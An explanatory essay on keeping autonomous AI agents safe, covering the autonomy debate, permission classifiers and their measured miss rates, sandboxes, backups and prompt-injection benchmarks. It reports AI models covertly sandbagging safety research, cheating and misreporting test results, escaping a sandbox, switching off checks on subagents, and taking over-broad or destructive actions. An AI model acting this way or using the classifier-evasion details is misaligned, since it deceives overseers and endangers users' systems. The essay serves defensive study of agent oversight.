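OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed noticeably less of some tasks when OpenAI framed them as safety research than when it framed similar tasks as research into making models more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was underperforming, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A refusal would at least have let the researchers give the job to someone else, whereas a weak result could lead them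 to drop a good idea.

Asking the agent whether it did the job properly is an unreliable check. Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most didn't admit it when asked. The shop's engineer would learn more from restoring last night's backup on a spare machine than from reading the agent's report.

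### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

The best-known argument against these agents is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell and three colleagues. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

Mitchell's paper starts from the premise that many modern agents analyse new situations and take actions that nobody defined in advance. This is hard to dispute, because an agent, unlike a fixed workflow, chooses its next step. Developers therefore can't test everything an agent might do.

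The paper then claims that the more control a user cedes, the greater the risks to people. This is probably true if nothing else changes. An agent that misunderstands the job can carry on until it has finished if nobody reviews its work. But developers can replace a human check with something better. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so a user who switched from manual approval to the classifier might be safer despite ceding control. Risk also depends on the agent's permissions.

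The paper's definition of full autonomy is unusually narrow, covering only systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that works all night without approvals but can't exceed those constraints is outside this definition. So the paper's conclusion doesn't rule out every agent that people now call fully autonomous.

The paper's remaining premise is that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits. It adds that the balance depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the kind of human involvement. If the balance depends on the task, full autonomy may be better for some tasks. Chen and colleagues' search for training methods might be one, since human direction didn't improve it. The paper's argument could still hold, because an agent that can exceed its constraints may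 not stay within the task for which someone judged it safe.

Confinement is a stronger reply. Feng and colleagues, who think the highest level of autonomy is usually too risky, make an exception for agents in a sandbox. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep hidden test data out of their agents' reach, scored the results with a separate program, and gave each method a fixed training budget. An agent that can't get past such limits isn't fully autonomous by Mitchell's definition, so the two sides agree on more than the paper's title suggests. They would still disagree about whether confinement works in practice, and the unauthorised actions during the British evaluation are a reason to doubt that it does.

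Even perfect confinement can't stop a wrong answer from doing harm when people act on it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen with agents that do safety research, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of that research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so the results could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then be confident that a new model is safe when it isn't. Chen and colleagues largely avoided the problem by choosing faults that existing benchmarks can measure, and they acknowledge that their results may not apply to research that is harder to judge.

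The paper's critics can also point out that models have improved since early 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher in Epoch's tests than the best models had a month earlier. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheats about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September. The two may not be in the same class, however.

But newer models are not better in every way. GPT-6 Astra did worse when OpenAI framed its work as safety research, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did essentially as well with that framing as without it. A company that has watched one version work safely for months can't assume that the next will do the same. Lower failure rates also may not reduce total harm. If an agent fails a tenth as often but its owner runs it ten times as much, the number of failures stays the same. An owner who trusts the agent more may also give it access to more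 valuable systems.

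## How are limits on an agent enforced, and do they hold?

An owner can tell an agent in its prompt not to do something, but the agent may do it anyway. The owner can also make the action impossible, for example by withholding a credential it requires.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested written rules and a technical gate in a small experiment. Coding agents worked with or without a one-page file of rules and had chances to do forbidden things, such as using a route into a service that the documentation marked "do not use". The gate, an ordinary filter with no AI in it, screened requests to the service. Agents attempted something forbidden in five of 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. When Dhuri removed the gate and gave the agents a neutral file, forbidden requests reached the service in seven of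 45 runs.

These numbers are too small to show whether the rules changed the agents' behaviour. A mistake in Dhuri's script also meant that agents with the rules file almost always worked behind the gate. The file did lower Codex's score on hidden tests, from 99% to 68%, because Codex followed a rule that clashed with the tasks.

### Credentials, rules and sandboxes

When an agent has narrow credentials, the system it connects to rejects any action they don't permit, including mistakes nobody foresaw. Read-only agents depend completely on narrow credentials. Replit promised a barrier of this kind after its agent deleted a customer's live database.

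The main drawback of limiting an agent's access is inconvenience. An agent that needs more access than it has must stop until someone grants it, so people are tempted to grant too much at the start. Agents can also grant too much access. In a case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude selected a role with full administrative control, but a permission classifier detected the mismatch.

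Agents may also have credentials that nobody meant to give them. Dhuri accidentally left four companies' API keys, which work like passwords, where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four, but no agent used another company's key.

The harness enforces allow and deny rules by comparing each proposed action with a list. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health set Claude Code not to approve messages to other people. Human-verified automation depends on such rules to decide which actions a person must see. The rules require few resources, but they cover only the actions their author thought of.

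A sandbox limits the damage from actions the rules allow. According to Vaughan (2026), the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex stops the agent from writing outside its current workspace and blocks network access by default. Sandboxes suit autonomous coding and research agents. Stateless workers can each have their own sandbox, which the orchestrator discards afterwards.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't contain the shop's actual repair, because that has to change the live server.

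Sandboxes can also have flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in an external tester's sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### How Anthropic's permission classifier works

Credentials that let an agent delete files permit foolish deletions as well as sensible ones. A permission classifier is meant to tell the two apart. Fully autonomous agents that work outside a sandbox depend on it most.

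In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without a check, since developers can review and reverse such edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to win approval, and the results because they might contain an attacker's text. Without this context, if the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

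The check has two stages. First, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. However, on a set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

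The classifier should never approve certain actions, called "hard denials", such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denials.

After an ordinary block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running unattended and cannot ask for approval, the harness ends the process instead, which at the shop could leave a repair half finished at 3 a.m.

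Orchestration needs an extra check because a subagent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so a task the user never wanted can look fully authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task and again when the subagent returns its work. The first check can block the task, but the second only adds a warning.

### How often classifiers miss

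Anthropic's published miss rates come from several tests. Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 real cases of overstepping and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a set Anthropic never saw.

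Two independent studies found much higher rates: *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Both used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to clear out old files without saying whose. The table gives the results for Claude Code.

| Test | Actions wrongly allowed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
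|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | 0.4%, on ordinary work |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4%, on ordinary work |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after the fixes | 7% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 81% overall; 70% of those the classifier checked | 32% of those it checked |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 54% | 37% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues say their 81% reflects a different kind of work and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. That is fair, but they tested requests like "free up some space on the server", so the higher rate is more relevant to the shop's owner.

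Yang and colleagues also tested the classifiers in Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, which approved 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. They found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three classifiers distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions. Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of unauthorised actions and 37% of authorised ones, while the other two blocked authorised actions slightly more often than unauthorised ones.

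Using a stronger model as the classifier didn't fix this. Codex and Qwen Code then missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the test, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a human reviewer with the same information might have approved them too. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request stating which files the agent could change, and whose they were. Miss rates on the same actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex, and false blocks fell to 2–3%.

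The agents also behaved better, proposing no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs with the added sentence. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of these runs, compared with 25% before.

So a precise request can prevent many of the actions a barrier would block, even though a general page of rules had no clear benefit in Dhuri's study. The shop's owner could write, "Delete only temporary files more than a week old, and keep all exports." However, Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and an owner without one may forget to mention the exports.

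Agents occasionally try to get past the checks. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers or broken permission checks, or started subagents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored (fewer than 100 per million). It did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

### Limiting and repairing the damage

Spending and rate limits cap the harm from a mistake that an agent repeats. If an agent can issue at most ten refunds a night, each worth at most $50, the shop can't lose more than $500 a night to wrong refunds. These limits matter most for fully autonomous agents and for orchestrators that can start hundreds of workers. At Anthropic, Claude once attempted to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software). The classifier caught the attempt, and a limit of ten pods an hour would also have contained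 it. Rate limits don't prevent harm from a single disastrous action, such as a deletion.

Limits on time and money may also stop useful work. Dhuri gave each step 15 minutes, and one agent's prepaid credit ran out at about two in the morning, which stopped the agent and cut its tests short.

Logs let people find out what happened, provided that the agent can't edit them, but they don't prevent anything. Dhuri judged the agents only from records they couldn't change. This mattered because in 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when it had passed the tests it wrote itself but failed more than half of the hidden ones. Every design needs logs, especially an orchestrated one, because a stateless worker keeps no memory of why it did something. Logs take up storage, and reading them takes time.

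Backups and rollback make some mistakes reversible. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that these measures are especially important when no person can catch an error before it takes effect, as with a fully autonomous agent. Some research systems build rollback into the approval step. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the harness reverses any command that the approver blocks and returns the reason to the agent.

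The shop would pay for extra storage and for the engineer's time to test the backups. If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent deletes the orders at 3 a.m., the shop would still lose three hours of orders. Backups also can't reverse emails or payments the agent has sent. The agent's credentials must not give it access to the backups, or one mistake could destroy both copies.

An off-switch only prevents further steps, and someone or something has to notice the problem in time to use it. Stopping the agent may not stop work it has already handed to other systems. In the incident with the 2,000 pods, Claude had also queued deletions, which might have run even if someone had closed the session. A good off-switch therefore cancels the queue and withdraws the agent's credentials as well. Off-switches are most useful for long autonomous runs that somebody is watching. At the shop, everyone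 is asleep, so only an automatic one would help.

### Why prompt injection threatens read-only agents too

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same context window, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Through prompt injection, an attacker who can't log in to the shop's systems may still be able to plant instructions in something the agent will read, such as the delivery notes on an order. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists web pages, bug reports and automated messages among the places where attackers can do this.

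Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. A read-only monitor that emails its reports could have all three. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had a flaw called EchoLeak that let an attacker obtain private data without the user doing anything.

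Removing any one of the three breaks the combination. The shop's monitor has to read the database, and customers will keep writing delivery notes, so the easiest one to remove is the monitor's ability to send data out freely. The owner could block its internet access and let it send the engineer's phone only a fixed form containing the disk reading and a folder name.

Memory can prolong an attack. Vaughan points out that an injection stored in an agent's saved context has another chance to work in every later session. A stateless worker does not keep the injected text after its task ends, but the text may remain in the system if the worker has already passed it to the orchestrator.

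### The Trajectory Labs evaluation and newer results

Besides the classifier, Claude Code's auto mode defends against injection with a separate program that scans what the agent's tools return and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to evaluate the system in July 2026, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or stolen data.

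None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no reviewer.

The Claude models did almost as well without auto mode. Anthropic reports an average attack success rate of 0.09% against its latest models with the permission checks switched off, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but it provides very little evidence of how much auto mode adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the attack success rate by more than two-thirds.

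The comparison between the companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attackers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, but this probably didn't favour Claude. Even with zero successes in 72 scenarios, about 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

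Later results are less reassuring. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in 60–80% of runs. The samples were tiny, and three successes in five runs could mean a true rate of anywhere from 15% to 95%, but even 15% is well above zero. Crosley concludes that developers should rely on operating-system isolation and control over outgoing network traffic.

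*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, places attacks in office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded in 10.0% of cases against both Claude Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2. The rate was 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark ranks models, not products with all their safeguards, so it doesn't refute the zero for auto mode. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from high numbers, while Anthropic benefits from low ones. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resists 97.13% of injections hidden in outside material.

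Success rates also depend on where the agent works and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Models have improved since. The Decoder reports that on a test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. But an attacker who can place an order at the shop every day can make many more than 15 attempts.

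### Which limits would save the shop's data?

If a read-only agent decides that last year's exports are junk, its credentials prevent it from deleting them, but it may still persuade the engineer to delete the folder. The agent's limits don't apply to her login, so the shop relies on a tested backup on another machine for protection.

If an orchestrator directs stateless workers, only one of them needs permission to delete, and only in the folder for temporary files. A fixed program can withhold that permission until another worker has confirmed the backup. Then it matters much less if the orchestrator's brief leaves out the accountants, because the server will block any attempt to delete the exports.

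When a command needs an engineer's approval, the harness should run exactly the command she approved. She might still approve deleting the wrong folder, so the harness could move the files to other storage for a month instead of deleting them. A recycle bin on the same disk wouldn't help, because it wouldn't free any space.

A fully autonomous agent needs most of these limits at once. The owner can restrict its deletions to temporary files, cap how much it may delete in a night, keep the backups out of its reach and have the harness wake the engineer if the classifier keeps blocking the agent. The classifier alone isn't enough, because it approved many unauthorised clean-ups in the independent tests. With these restrictions, the agent will sometimes fail to free enough space. The shop may then stop taking orders until the engineer gets up, losing a night's sales but keeping its data.
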